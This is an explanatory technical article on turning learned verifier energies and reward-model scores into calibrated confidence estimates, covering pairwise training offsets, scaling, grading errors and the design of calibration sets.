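# Turning verifier energies and reward scores into calibrated confidence

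## What a learned verifier outputs and what a confidence estimate must say

A learned verifier is a trained model that scores a proposed answer to a question. Developers mostly use verifiers to choose among several answers from a language model, which only requires comparing their scores. Someone deciding how far to trust the chosen answer also needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Suppose a language model answers a mathematics question on a homework site, a verifier gives the answer an energy of −2, and the site has to decide whether to show it to a student. Lower energies are better, so −2 is better than −1 and worse than −3. But the energy alone does not show whether answers with that score are right 95 times in 100 or 40 times in 100. Calibration means measuring how often answers with a given score are right and using the result to turn the score into a probability.

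The term "energy" comes from energy-based models, which *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes in general form. Such a model takes an input X and a candidate answer Y and returns one number, E(Y, X), which is smaller the better Y fits X. It predicts the Y with the lowest energy. Most work on language models uses the opposite sign and calls the scores rewards or logits, so a reward of 2 is the same score as an energy of −2.

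The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes learned verifiers from symbolic ones such as compilers, unit tests and proof checkers. A symbolic verifier returns pass or fail, and there is no confidence to estimate for the property it checks, so calibration is a problem only for learned verifiers.

### Kinds of verifier

Learned verifiers differ in what they train on, and this limits what their output can mean.

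| Kind of verifier | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Single answers, each with a label of correct or incorrect | A logit, usually squashed to between 0 and 1 |
| Reward model | Pairs of answers, one better than the other | A reward with no fixed range, higher for better |
| Energy-based verifier | Often correct and incorrect answers to the same question, in pairs | An energy with no fixed range, lower for better |
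| Process reward model | Labels on the steps of a solution | A score after each step, usually between 0 and 1 |
| Language model as verifier | "Yes" or "No" labels, or nothing beyond ordinary training | The probability of a token such as "Yes" or "True" |

The classifier comes closest to a confidence estimate by design. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to fine-tune a language model on correct and incorrect solutions with binary cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model puts more probability on the right label. The paper also gives an example of a classifier making a serious error. In the problem, a customer cancels a $60 cable package and buys three streaming services at $10 a month each, two of them with a 20% discount for bundling, which saves $34. One solution overlooked the word "each", counted only one of the bundled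 services, and put the saving at $42. The classifier scored that solution 0.999. This error alone doesn't show that the classifier is miscalibrated, because calibration is measured over many answers, and even a perfectly calibrated verifier would be wrong about once in every thousand solutions it scores 0.999.

A reward model trained on pairs of answers usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer a beats answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that this probability depends only on the difference between the rewards.

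Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, built an energy-based verifier for mathematics on the same principle. They group sampled solutions by question and compare every correct solution in a group with every incorrect one. The loss is large unless the correct solution has clearly lower energy. Training skips questions whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect, since they yield no pairs. The verifier therefore never trains on a question where every candidate is wrong, which is the case the homework site most needs to catch. Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, traces this gap to an offset that such training does not fix, so the verifier learns no energy level above which an answer is unacceptable.

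The rows of the table overlap because "energy-based" describes how a score is interpreted more than it describes a separate kind of model. Jiang and colleagues themselves interpret a classifier's logits as negative energies, and Dai and Du treat every verifier this way.

Process reward models score unfinished work. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the score's target as the success probability, the chance that the language model will reach a correct final answer if it continues from that point. That chance depends on which language model is continuing, but a process reward model does not receive this information as an input. A strong model might complete a half-finished proof nine times in ten, while a small one might almost always fail. Park and colleagues found that even the best process reward models often overestimate this probability, most of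 all for weak language models and hard problems.

The last row needs no separate scoring head. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows a model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and looks at the logits for the next token. It pools the logits for the spellings of "True" (with a capital, with a leading space and so on), does the same for "False", and passes the difference through σ. The model never writes a percentage. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a model for this task and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a stronger version, the model first writes out its reasoning, and they average the score over 32 attempts. On the streaming problem, that version gave the wrong solution a score of 0.0015.

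Three of the five kinds return numbers between 0 and 1, but that range is weak evidence that the numbers are probabilities, since σ maps any real number into it. Flipping the sign of the homework answer's −2 and applying σ gives σ(2) = 0.88, but nothing said so far justifies telling the student "88%". A verifier can even be defined without reference to probability. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a reward model as a verifier if it gives correct responses non-negligibly higher rewards than incorrect ones. Under that definition, −2 has meaning only in comparison with another score.

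### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate is calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every value p that it takes. Of all the answers given confidence 0.7, 70% are correct, and likewise for 0.2 and 0.95. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use the same condition. The probability runs over some population of questions and answers, so the same estimate can be calibrated on school arithmetic and badly off on olympiad problems.

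Calibrating a raw score means finding the probability that an answer is correct given its score. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) writes this as Pr(V = 1 | R = r), where R is the reward and V is 1 if the answer is correct. The value at r = 2 is the number the homework site lacks. The paper defines this function separately for each prompt, so a site that fits one function for all its questions also assumes that a given score implies the same probability of correctness on every question.

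Discrimination is a different property, which describes how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts ties as half, so a score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every energy by ten doesn't change it.

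Measured values vary a good deal with the information available to the verifier. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares two verifiers on 104,160 solutions to competition mathematics problems. One checks the final answer against a reference answer and reaches 0.983, while the other judges the solution without a reference and reaches 0.871. In *UniScale* (2026), the figure is 0.81 on 105,840 sampled answers. Correct answers in that sample had a mean score of 0.88. This mean describes only answers already known to be correct, so it does not show that an answer scoring 0.88 has an 88% chance of being correct. Checking calibration requires the share of all answers scoring 0.88 that are correct.

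Confidence can easily be calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose 620 of 1,000 answers are correct, and every answer gets the base rate, 0.62, as its confidence. Of the answers with confidence 0.62, 62% are correct, so the definition of calibration holds exactly. But every correct answer ties with every incorrect one, so AUROC is 0.5. The homework site could only show all the answers and be wrong 38% of the time, or show none. This example is common in the literature. Wang and colleagues use it, *JUCAL* (2026) gives a version with a classifier that ignores its input, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives one with a model that states 30% on every item.

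The reverse failure is also easy to construct. If the 620 correct answers get confidence 0.51 and the 380 incorrect ones get 0.50, AUROC is 1 and a cut-off at 0.505 separates the two groups perfectly, but both stated probabilities are wrong.

Real systems drift towards the constant forecast. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that methods based on temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number, achieved competitive calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) but poor AUROC. Most of the fitted temperatures were between 5 and 10, large enough to flatten all the confidences towards overall accuracy. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals had calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, so calibration error alone could not distinguish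 them. But resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, was more than twice as high for agreement among repeated samples as for the model's stated confidence. The pooled comparison used different questions for each signal, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain.

### Which uses need a probability

LeCun and colleagues listed four questions that an energy-based model can be used to answer: which answer is best, which of two answers is better, whether a given answer is acceptable, and how probable each answer is. They observed that choosing the best answer requires only that the correct one have the lowest energy, so the exact values of the other energies don't matter.

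Best-of-N is a modern form of this first question. It samples N answers to a problem and keeps the one the verifier scores best. Park and colleagues note that it needs no calibration, because any monotonic transformation of the true success probability preserves the ranking. The gains can still be large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4% by ranking one model's answers with their reasoning verifier.

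The system must also decide whether to show the winner. In selective answering, it answers when confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the fraction of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the homework site answers 150 of 200 questions and gets 12 of them wrong, its coverage is 0.75 and its selective risk is 0.08. The selection method in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows a candidate answer only if the calibrated probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns "I don't know".

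A system can decide when to abstain without using a probability. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) sets a threshold on a risk score that "need not be a calibrated probability" and then measures the error rate of the admitted answers directly. With enough labelled answers, the homework site could do the same with raw energies. It would then know the overall error rate for answers below the cut-off, which may be enough, but not how likely a particular answer is to be right. The site would need that probability if it worried more about misleading a beginner than an expert.

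The same need is greater when an answer is routed to a person. A teacher can weigh "0.6" against their own reading of the solution, but can't do that with "−2". LeCun and colleagues pointed out that energies are "uncalibrated (i.e. measured in arbitrary units)", which is a problem whether a person or another machine uses them. Nothing guarantees that two separately trained models use commensurate scales. This makes it hard to combine several verifiers, as in *FUSE* (2026), because an energy of −2 from one verifier may be stronger evidence than −5 from another.

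A sampling budget puts the probability straight into a formula. If each new attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then reaching at least one correct attempt with probability C takes about

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For C = 0.99, p = 0.9 calls for 2 attempts, p = 0.5 for 7 and p = 0.1 for 44. A verifier that reports 0.9 when the truth is 0.1 will stop the search after 2 attempts, and the chance that either is correct is then 19%.

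Park and colleagues tried this with process reward models and a ceiling of 64 attempts. With a small Llama model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, one attempt solved 22.6% of problems and best-of-64 solved 47.6%. Budgets set from the raw scores averaged about one attempt per problem and solved 22.8%, losing nearly all the benefit of sampling. After calibration, the budgets averaged 64% of the ceiling and accuracy was 46.2%. Some of that recovery came from using a deliberately low estimate of p (its 10th percentile) instead of a central one. Still, the raw scores were clearly too high, and Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) describe the same pattern in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, where inflated scores lead the search to use too little compute on hard problems and to settle on wrong solutions.

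The same score often has several of these uses. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, train a verifier that reads all the sampled answers to a question at once. They use its output to pick the best answer, to estimate how likely that answer is to be correct, and to stop generation early once a candidate's score passes a threshold. Distorting the scale without changing the order of the scores would not affect which answer is picked, but it would make the estimated probability wrong.

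### The order of the work

Turning −2 into a probability the homework site can act on takes several steps. The first is to identify what information the raw score lacks, which the conversion must supply. Next, someone has to define what counts as correct and collect labelled answers, since a fitted curve can only predict the event its labels record. The next steps are to fit the curve and test it on answers not used in the fit. A curve that is well calibrated on average may still be wrong for some kinds of question, so this needs a separate check before anyone uses the probabilities to decline questions or keep the error rate below a target. Once the system is running, the questions and the models change, so the site has to keep collecting labels to check whether answers given 0.7 are still correct about 70% of the time.

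## Why a raw energy or reward is not a probability

The standard formula for turning energies into numbers between 0 and 1 is the Gibbs distribution. It gives an answer Y to a question X the probability

P(Y | X) = e^(−βE(Y, X)) / Z(X), with Z(X) = Σ e^(−βE(y, X)),

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. Z(X), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β sets the scale, the factor that turns a difference in energy into log-odds. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so 0.5 has log-odds 0 and 0.88 has log-odds 2.) Machine-learning papers usually call the same formula a softmax.

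LeCun and colleagues argued that normalising over all possible outputs is the only consistent way to make the energies of separately trained models comparable. They also warned that normalising does not make the results good probability estimates, because their quality depends on how the model learned its energies.

For written answers, it is also impossible to compute Z(X), because the sum covers every text that a language model might write. Jiang and colleagues point out that ranking doesn't need Z(X), since it is the same for every answer to a question. A developer who wants a probability can sum over the few sampled candidates instead, but the resulting probabilities add up to 1 even if none of the candidates is correct.

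### The offset that training leaves free

Suppose someone takes a trained verifier and adds a number c(X) to the energy of every answer to question X, with a different number for each question if they like. The numerator of the Gibbs formula gains a factor e^(−βc(X)), and so does every term in the denominator:

e^(−β(E(Y, X) + c(X))) / Σ e^(−β(E(y, X) + c(X))) = e^(−βE(Y, X)) / Σ e^(−βE(y, X)).

The factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. Marín shows that the offset also cancels in the usual training losses:

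- The likelihood loss is E(Y⁺, X) − F(X), where Y⁺ is the correct answer and F(X) = −(1/β) log Σ e^(−βE(y, X)) is the free energy, a smoothed minimum of the energies on the list. Both terms rise by c(X), so their difference does not change.
- The margin loss is max(0, m + E(Y⁺, X) − E(Y⁻, X)), where Y⁻ is the incorrect answer with the lowest energy and m is the gap that the developer asks for. Here c(X) enters once with a plus and once with a minus.
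- The Bradley-Terry loss for a correct and an incorrect answer is log(1 + e^(E(Y⁺, X) − E(Y⁻, X))), and the same subtraction removes c(X).

Two verifiers that differ only in c(X) therefore have the same loss on every training example, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

For example, a verifier might give the two answers to question A energies of −3 and −1, and the two answers to question B energies of 2 and 4. With β = 1, the softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12 for both questions, because it depends only on the gap between the energies, which is 2 in each case. The lower-energy answer to B gets 0.88 even if both answers are wrong.

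Statistical work on paired comparisons contains the same result. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry scores that fit the preferences exactly are unique only up to an added constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that a single constant covers a whole collection of items only if chains of comparisons link all of them. If people compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Verifier training usually compares only answers to the same question, so each question has its own constant.

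### The scale

The energies do not determine the scale either. Multiplying every energy by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an energy gap does not determine a probability until someone chooses β. For question A, the better answer has probability 0.73 with β = 0.5, 0.88 with β = 1 and 0.98 with β = 2.

Training with β set to 1 can determine the scale if the comparisons are noisy. When one answer beats another in 88 comparisons out of 100, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a gap of 2. But when the labels record correctness, the correct answer in a pair wins every time, and a wider gap always gives a lower loss. The loss is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. A verifier that already orders its training pairs correctly can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its energies. Pairs in the wrong order limit this growth, since their loss increases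 with the gap. The final scale also depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights.

With the margin loss, the choice of m determines the scale of the energies, because doubling m and every energy doubles the loss.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

People may read the 0.88 for question A as any of three probabilities. These begin to differ as soon as the list of candidates changes, for example if it gains a third candidate that is a copy of A's better answer, also with energy −3.

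| Probability | Meaning | Better answer to A, after the copy joins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the list | The chance that this is the right candidate, if exactly one on the list is right | Falls from 0.88 to 0.47 |
| Of winning a pair | The chance that this answer beats one particular rival | Stays at 0.88 against the answer with energy −1 |
| Of being correct | The share of answers like this one that are right | Does not change |

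With only two candidates, the list probability and the pair probability have the same formula, which makes them easy to mix up.

The probability of winning a pair is closely related to the probability of being correct. Let answers a and b be correct with probabilities p and q, independently of each other. If exactly one of them is correct, the chance that it is a is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)),

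and the log-odds of this quantity are log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)). So a pairwise verifier with perfect training could learn the difference between the two answers' log-odds of being correct. A gap of 2 fits p = 0.95 and q = 0.72. It fits 0.50 and 0.12 equally well, and also 0.05 and 0.007. In the first case the homework site should probably show answer a, and in the last it certainly shouldn't. The energy of a is minus its log-odds of being correct, plus the unknown c(X).

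That case is favourable because the pairs record correctness. Many reward models learn from people's preferences, which can depend on other things. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives the example of a habitual liking for concise answers or familiar formats. Bradley-Terry scores can represent this habit perfectly, and the habit reverses the order of two answers whenever it outweighs the quality difference people noticed. The reward model could then predict every vote correctly and still rank a short wrong answer above a long right one.

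Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. The paper's test is to add up the log-odds around a cycle of comparisons. If a beats b with log-odds 1 and b beats c with log-odds 1, any scores that fit both results imply that a beats c with log-odds 2, or 88% of the time. If people are evenly split between a and c, no scores fit all three results. Developers fit the model anyway and get a compromise, so even the pair probabilities are approximate.

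### What the Energy Outcome Reward Model learns

Jiang and colleagues built a verifier, the Energy Outcome Reward Model (EORM), that shows how well pairwise training works for ranking and what it omits. EORM is a small transformer that takes a question and a proposed solution and returns one energy. They trained it on about 15 million labelled solutions, which five language models wrote for problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss given above, averaged over each question's pairs.

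Using EORM to pick the lowest-energy solution out of 256 raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 76.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 63.7% on MATH. Qwen 2.5 7B had less room to improve on GSM8K, where it rose from 89.5% to 92.8%. On MATH it gained only 2.4 points, reaching 65.8%. On four tests from outside EORM's training data, including the AIME and AMC contests, average accuracy with 64 solutions per problem rose from 37.2% to 49.9% for Llama 3 and from 61.1% to 74.3% for Qwen. Adding a different constant to each problem's energies would not change any of these figures.

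Jiang and colleagues prove that skipping questions whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect does not harm their objective. They set the loss of such a question to zero, so its gradient is also zero, and the average gradient over the remaining questions points in the same direction as the average over all of them. The proof is sound, but it works because the objective does not measure how good a question's answers are overall. Neither a question that every model gets right nor one that every model gets wrong has any effect on the verifier.

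Skipping mainly removes very hard and very easy problems. If a language model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 256 fail is 0.999^256, or about 77%. If it instead fails once in a thousand attempts, all 256 succeed with the same probability, and the problem is also skipped. These problems would best train a verifier to tell a list of good answers from a list of bad ones.

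Keeping them would not help by itself, though, because the pairwise loss cannot use them. The remaining questions train the verifier only to separate answers to the same question. Jiang and colleagues define the ideal result using a separate threshold for each question, with all its correct solutions below that threshold. Suppose now that the lower-energy answer is correct for both A and B. Any threshold between −3 and −1 separates A's answers, and any between 2 and 4 separates B's. No single threshold works for both, because one that admits B's correct answer at 2 also admits A's incorrect answer at −1. AUROC is 1 within each question but 0.75 over the four answers together, because one of the four correct-incorrect pairs is in the wrong order.

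Jiang and colleagues do not present the energies as probabilities. They say EORM's training does not require calibrated probabilities and leave converting the energies into confidence estimates for future work.

### Why correctness labels fix the offset

A classifier with a single logit s assigns an answer the probability σ(s) of being correct. Its cross-entropy loss is −log σ(s) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(s)) for an incorrect one. Because the loss applies to each answer separately, a constant added to s does not cancel as it would in a difference between two energies.

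Both answers to question B are wrong. With s equal to minus the energy, the two cross-entropy losses add up to 0.145 at energies 2 and 4. Lowering both energies by 5, to A's values of −3 and −1, raises the total to 4.36. The pairwise loss is undefined at both sets of energies because there is no correct answer to pair with a wrong one. A model trained with cross-entropy can therefore learn from the questions that EORM skips.

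Jiang and colleagues explain that a classifier with a single logit s is equivalent to a model with two energies, −s for the verdict "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Flipping the sign of the homework answer's −2 and applying σ also compares it with an energy of 0. This is reasonable for a classifier, because training on labels fixes what 0 means. A pairwise verifier has no such reference point, so its zero could lie anywhere.

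In principle, training with cross-entropy also puts a classifier's outputs on the right scale. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, notes that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If 70% of answers of some kind are correct, the best output for them is 0.7. But this holds only at the minimum of the loss over the whole population, which a real classifier can miss for several reasons.

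Overfitting is one cause of overconfidence. A large network can fit nearly all of its training labels and then lower the loss further by making every logit larger. It still makes mistakes on new answers, but now with extreme probabilities. Roitman warns that fine-tuned transformers are almost always overconfident and gives 0.10 to 0.15 as a typical calibration error before correction, though this is a practitioner's rule of thumb.

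The probabilities can also be wrong if the share of correct answers differs between training and use. Developers often train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If only one in five of the homework site's answers is correct, an answer with a score of 0.88 is right only about 65% of the time. This assumes that both correct and incorrect answers look the same as they did in training. A site that knows its base rate can correct for this change.

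A change in the language model that writes the answers is harder to correct for, because the answers look different. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of EORM on solutions from four of five language models, then used each version to rerank solutions from the fifth. On MATH, accuracy after reranking Mistral 7B's solutions was 23.0%, compared with 48.8% when Mistral's solutions were in the training data. On GSM8K, accuracy for Llama 3 fell from 90.7% to 76.6%, which is what Llama 3 scores without a verifier. EORM is not a classifier, but if a new generator can disrupt the order of its scores this much, a classifier's probabilities probably won't stay accurate either.

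The generator can change while the verifier is in use. Roitman points out that when developers train a language model against a reward model, the distribution of rewards shifts as the language model improves, so a conversion from reward to probability fitted earlier in training stops being valid.

### Thresholds on the free energy or the top probability

The homework site could also use the raw energies to withhold an answer when every candidate looks bad. Two common ways to do this are to set a threshold on the free energy F(X) or on the highest softmax probability.

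With β = 1, the free energy is −3.13 for question A and 1.87 for question B. A threshold of 0 would show the answer to A and withhold the answer to B, which is the right decision if both of B's answers are wrong. But the difference of 5 between the free energies comes entirely from an offset that the loss does not determine. A verifier with energies of 2 and 4 for A and −3 and −1 for B would fit the same data equally well, and the site would then make the opposite decisions. A threshold on the lowest energy has the same problem.

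The offset cancels in the softmax, so it doesn't affect the top probability. That probability is therefore 0.88 for both questions, and no threshold on it can separate them. Marín describes two ways it can be misleading. Four equally bad options get 0.25 each, the same as four equally good ones. And if one bad option is slightly less bad than the rest, it can get most of the probability, because softmax is exponential in the energy gap.

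Both methods sometimes work. The same weights produce all of a neural network's energies, so c(X) cannot vary freely from one question to the next. If clear algebra lowers the energy of correct solutions across thousands of training questions, it will probably do so on a new question too, and a list without any clear algebra will tend to have higher energies overall. Marín attributes the success of free-energy thresholds to "regularities that training happens to produce". The top probability can help because the energies are often close together when nothing fits, which makes the softmax flat. In one of Marín's examples, a request about an alarm matched none of three options, and the softmax gave each about a third.

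The size of this problem depends on how wrong the options are. Marín measured how well a plain softmax model separated inputs with an acceptable option from inputs without one. AUROC was 0.963 on questions that people had written to fall outside the system's scope. In two experiments on support tickets whose correct queue was missing from the list, it was 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The remaining queues were plausible and similar to the right one. Wrong answers to a homework problem usually resemble right ones too, so the ticket result is probably the better guide for the site.

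In a later experiment, the softmax had an AUROC of 0.711. When no option was correct, it still assigned one a probability of at least 0.9 in 28.9% of cases. A version that included "none of these" with a fixed energy of zero reached 0.861 and made that mistake in 5.2% of cases, but Marín credits most of the improvement to training on lists with no correct option, which this softmax model never saw in training.

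### Which scores keep their meaning across questions

Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, tested directly whether a score's size means the same thing from one question to the next, a property that they call its calibration scope. They used two versions of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B: the base model and a chat model with further training to follow instructions. Each version wrote 100 solutions to every problem in MATH500 and then scored its own solutions in four ways:

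- Self-verification asks the model whether the solution is correct and compares the probabilities of a tick and a cross as the next token.
- The power score is the probability of the whole solution, raised to the fourth power.
- The perplexity score is the average probability per token (a geometric mean).
- The contrastive score divides the solution's probability with prior reasoning in the prompt by its probability without it.

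They pooled all the solutions and computed the Spearman correlation between score and correctness, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. If a score orders the solutions well within each question but its overall level varies arbitrarily from question to question, this correlation will be low. The "hard" columns keep only questions that the model solved in fewer than half of its attempts.

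| Score | Base, all | Base, hard | Chat, all | Chat, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | 0.510 | 0.275 | 0.472 | 0.217 |
| Power | 0.338 | 0.111 | 0.493 | 0.154 |
| Perplexity | 0.252 | 0.123 | −0.148 | −0.012 |
| Contrastive | 0.036 | −0.042 | −0.323 | −0.020 |

The self-verification row uses a prompt with a written countdown before the verdict, but versions without the countdown did almost as well. Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across the table, because the maximum possible value depends on how often the model is right. Correctness takes only two values, so even a perfect score could not reach 1. The maximum is √(3q(1 − q)), where q is the share of correct solutions. This is about 0.87 for the base model, which was right 49% of the time, and 0.69 for the chat model, which was right 80%.

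Self-verification holds up best on the hard questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its form, which compares "correct" with "incorrect" for one solution in the same way for every question, as a classifier does. The other scores are calculated from the probability of the text, so properties other than correctness affect them. The power score falls as a solution gets longer, whether or not the solution is right. It performs best on the chat model over all questions, but Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the easy ones, where the model's most probable solutions are usually correct. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is. The chat model writes its wrong solutions fluently, so on that model a better perplexity score goes with a slightly lower chance of being right.

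The experiment covers one small model and one benchmark, and none of the four scores comes from a trained verifier, so it bears on EORM only by analogy. Cheng and colleagues also go too far in calling self-verification comparable across questions "by construction". The fixed form gives every question the same reference point, but the model can still be more lenient on some topics than on others. Roitman similarly notes that the same reward may correspond to different chances of success on a coding question and a piece of creative writing. Neither a rank correlation nor AUROC can show whether answers scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time.

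## Choosing the event to predict and collecting labelled answers

To interpret a confidence of 0.7, we need to know which event should happen 70% of the time. For the homework site, the event could be that the final answer is right, that a half-written solution will end in the right answer, or that a teacher would approve the solution. One of these can happen without the others. If two errors cancel out, the final answer is right, but a teacher would reject the solution. A half-written solution that contains a mistake may still reach the right answer if the language model corrects it.

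A verifier's scores can be calibrated to an event it wasn't trained to predict, because calibration only measures how often the labelled event happens at each score. But if the score carries little information about the event, every answer gets nearly the same probability. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an example with a small language model that gets 20.9% of GSM8K problems right in a single attempt. Picking the best of 32 attempts with a verifier that checked only the answer's format gave 21.3%. If the answers had been labelled for good formatting, this verifier could have had excellent calibration and discrimination and still been almost no help in finding correct answers.

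The definition also has to cover awkward cases, such as a solution cut off at the length limit, or "0.5" where the reference answer is "1/2". Kim and colleagues count an answer as correct if a check in SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, shows that it equals the reference. They also tried methods that need less computation to decide whether two sampled answers were the same. Exact text matching gave the same result as SymPy on 99% of pairs, while a lenient measure of similarity in meaning did so on only 61%.

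### Success rates from repeated completions

A half-written solution has no final answer to mark, so Park and colleagues have the language model independently complete the solution n times from each step. They count the number Z of completions that reach the correct answer and use Z/n as the label. This estimates the probability p that the same language model, with the same sampling settings, reaches the correct answer from that step.

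The standard error of Z/n is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many completions. The formula is misleading when every completion fails, because substituting 0 for p gives an error of zero. The last column below therefore shows the largest p for which all n completions would fail at least 5% of the time.

| Completions | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 | Largest p consistent with no successes |
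|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

These labels take a lot of compute. Labelling four ten-step solutions to a single question, with 16 completions per step, takes 640 completions. If the goal is to estimate the average success rate at each score, errors in individual labels largely cancel, so it is usually better to cover more questions with fewer completions each.

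The errors don't cancel when someone fits a low percentile of p, as Park and colleagues do to set cautious sampling budgets. Suppose every half-written solution has a success probability of exactly 0.5 and each label is the success rate over 8 completions. The 10th percentile of the labels is then 0.25, while the true 10th percentile is 0.5.

### Which answers belong in the calibration set

The calibration set should be a sample of what the site will score, with answers from the language model the site uses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.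 The same reward can therefore mean different things for different language models, so the site needs new labels if it later changes its model.

The site should also produce the answers with the same prompt, temperature, number of samples and rule for choosing among the samples that it will use in deployment.

None of the labelled answers should come from the verifier's training data. A verifier usually tells right answers from wrong ones better when it has trained on them, so a map fitted to those scores will be too optimistic. Near-copies of a question can also cause overlap. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) removed training examples that matched a test question, along with everything else derived from the same source.

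Any split of the data should keep all the answers to a question together, because they share its difficulty. Llama 3 8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. Iyengar calculates from the measured success rates that ten attempts solve 61% of the problems, compared with the 96% they would solve if every problem were equally hard. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 attempts per problem, also found many problems where correct solutions rarely appear.

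If some answers to a problem go into the fitting data and others into the test data, the curve will look more accurate than it will be on new problems, because it was fitted to some of the same problems it is tested on. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, avoids this by splitting the data by problem, with 30% for training the verifier, 40% for calibration and 30% for testing. Balaji then uses one answer per problem and repeats the analysis with fresh draws.

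### Grading errors

Graders make mistakes, and these carry over into the fitted probabilities. Suppose a grader passes a share f of wrong answers and fails a share m of correct ones. If a share p of the answers at some score are really correct, the labels will show

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

In Iyengar's data on eight language models acting as judges, a judge picked at random passed 93.1% of the correct MATH500 answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. If these verdicts are used as labels, a group of answers that is 70% correct looks 80% correct, and one that is 20% correct looks 59% correct. The fitted curve would be too high wherever the true share of correct answers is below 88%. Testing it on more answers labelled by the same judges would not reveal the problem, because the test labels have the same errors.

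Solving the equation for p gives (q − f)/(1 − m − f). The site can estimate f and m by having a teacher regrade a random subset of answers. The correction assumes the same error rates at every score, which is doubtful because a wrong answer that looks right may fool both the grader and the verifier. A safer approach is to regrade enough answers to estimate f and m separately for high and low scores. The rates also differ between questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar found a rank correlation of 0.65 between a question's difficulty and how often the judges passed its wrong answers.

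Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the wrong MATH500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of using just one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

Unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the results, are also imperfect graders. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to it. Iyengar treated the HumanEval+ results as the truth and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. An error rate measured on one language model's programs may therefore be very inaccurate for another's.

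The grader should also be independent of the verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs with the original tests and graded them with the larger set. They point out that using the original tests for both would have hidden the errors they found. Similarly, if the homework site's verifier also supplied the labels, the fitted curve would only measure how often the verifier agrees with itself.

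### How selection changes what a score means

A score on an answer picked from several samples does not mean the same as that score on a single sample. Suppose half of the homework site's questions are easy and half are hard, and its language model gets the easy ones right 90% of the time and the hard ones 2% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones.

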